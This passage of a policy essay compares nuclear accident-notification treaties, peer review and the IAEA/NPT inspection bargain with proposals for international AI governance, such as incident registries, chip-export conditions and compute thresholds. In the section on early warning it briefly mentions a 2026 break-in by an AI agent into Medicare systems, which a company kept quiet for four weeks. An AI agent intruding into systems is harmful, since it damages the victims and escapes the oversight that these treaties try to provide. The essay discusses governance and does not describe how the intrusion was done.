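Governments signed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986. The treaty requires the state where an accident happened to promptly tell the countries at risk what happened, where and when, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Its members must keep their nuclear regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years they report on the safety of their plants and are questioned by other members, but the convention sets no penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed stricter requirements, including upgrades to old plants, but in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

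Electricity companies formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident. It sends engineers from other companies to a plant for a few weeks to tell its managers what to improve. The reports are confidential, so managers can be frank, but the public can't check whether managers act on the advice. Operators have a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant can close others, as happened in Germany and Japan after Fukushima.

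### The nearest equivalents for AI

A pledge made in Paris on 9 November 2026 comes closest to early notification. Governments, researchers and leading AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). In October, about 400 scientists had gone further, calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers existing EU law sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

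Even a binding treaty would not have guaranteed Australia an earlier warning. The Soviet state ran Chernobyl and knew about the accident, but news of the Medicare break-in stayed within a private company for four weeks, during which the company's government could not pass it on. An AI treaty would therefore need national laws that make companies report incidents to their own governments. AI incidents are also easier to conceal. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout, but the victim of a break-in by an AI agent must find the traces in its own computers, as Hugging Face did and the Australian government did not.

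AI companies would find peer review harder than electricity companies do, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Many electricity companies served separate regions and lost nothing by helping one another. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. In September six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

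Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a body like the American aviation regulator, with mandatory outside testing and the legal power to block a release.

Trager's proposal is closest to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because it would judge governments rather than inspect companies. It copies the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The task force checks whether each country's laws stop money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks then avoid the listed countries. About 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

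An AI body could work the same way, with members refusing to trade AI technology with poorly regulated countries. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold its chip-making machines. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months and expects the United States and China to join if their trading partners do. That may be optimistic, since China has prepared for years to manage without Western chip technology.

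### Fuel and reactors in return for inspection

Governments also controlled nuclear technology by attaching conditions to its supply. The IAEA, founded in 1957, works to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace and prosperity, and checks that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return they gained a claim to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, which showed the weakness of earlier arrangements. Since 1992 the main exporters have generally sold reactors and fuel only to states that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material.

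Belfield proposes a similar exchange for AI. An international agency would set standards, inspect data centres and help countries benefit from the technology. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. The strictest rules would apply to training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Most sovereign models are trained with far fewer, so their makers would at first be exempt from the strictest rules.

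Dependent states might like this bargain if it guaranteed them chips, because it would ease the fear of being cut off that leads many of them to build their own programmes. It would not necessarily reduce the number of programmes. The IAEA helped to spread reactors as well as inspecting them, and an AI agency that both promoted and supervised the technology would probably lead to more national programmes under better supervision.

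However, the nuclear bargain is a poor model for preventing accidents. IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material has not gone missing, and most of the agency's advice on reactor safety is voluntary. The inspectors also work mainly in states without nuclear weapons, whereas the AI accidents of 2026 happened at the companies that supply everyone else. An AI agency that exempted the producer states would miss the greatest danger. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inspection soon. Chatham House argues that Washington has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty and that Beijing can't let outsiders see confidential model weights.

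Countries that buy AI could reverse the bargain by setting conditions for the companies that sell it. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to admit AI companies to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). More than 30 leaders have endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Buyers would not need permission from Washington or Beijing, but governments that fear losing American models would have to threaten to exclude them.

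Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* makes a more drastic proposal to stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips that run approved ones. It argues that such a pause could last a decade or more, because ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. It concedes that nobody could detect a small model trained on one computer. But a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips and months or years of work, which would be hard to hide.

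Countries that had not yet caught up would have to accept staying behind. The Soviet Union refused similar terms after the Second World War. It rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance.

### The dispute over the analogy

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Much of this literature concerns weapons and treaties, so scholars mostly debate whether AI needs similar institutions, and less why countries build reactors. Supporters of the comparison point out that both technologies have civil and military uses and could do global harm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents because they combine legal promises with inspection. Accascina (2026), in *UN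 Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, stresses that the IAEA gives countries without nuclear programmes an assurance they could never have obtained alone. Only Britain and the United States now test frontier models under agreements with the leading companies, and Accascina asks why the other 191 countries should go without.

Critics reply that software is much harder to track than uranium and that AI changes faster than treaties can. They add that governments don't agree on AI's dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Belfield answers that training a frontier model needs enormous, visible data centres, and that testing models will produce the missing evidence about their dangers.

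That answer depends on frontier models continuing to need more and more compute, as Belfield acknowledges. As training methods improve, developers could make increasingly capable models while staying under a fixed limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more developers and more national programmes under the rules.

The record of the nuclear institutions is also disputed. Free Beacon objects that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the NPT, and credits American promises to defend allies with keeping the number so low. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* recalls that North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. If American promises deserve much of the credit, the June cut-off was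 a step in the wrong direction, because it gave allies a reason to doubt such promises in AI.

Hatz's review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends the comparison even where the two technologies differ, because researchers can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. It also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can tell which outcomes were due to luck. That problem is less severe for nuclear power than for weapons, because dozens of countries made separate decisions about reactors, though they were all reacting to the same few accidents.
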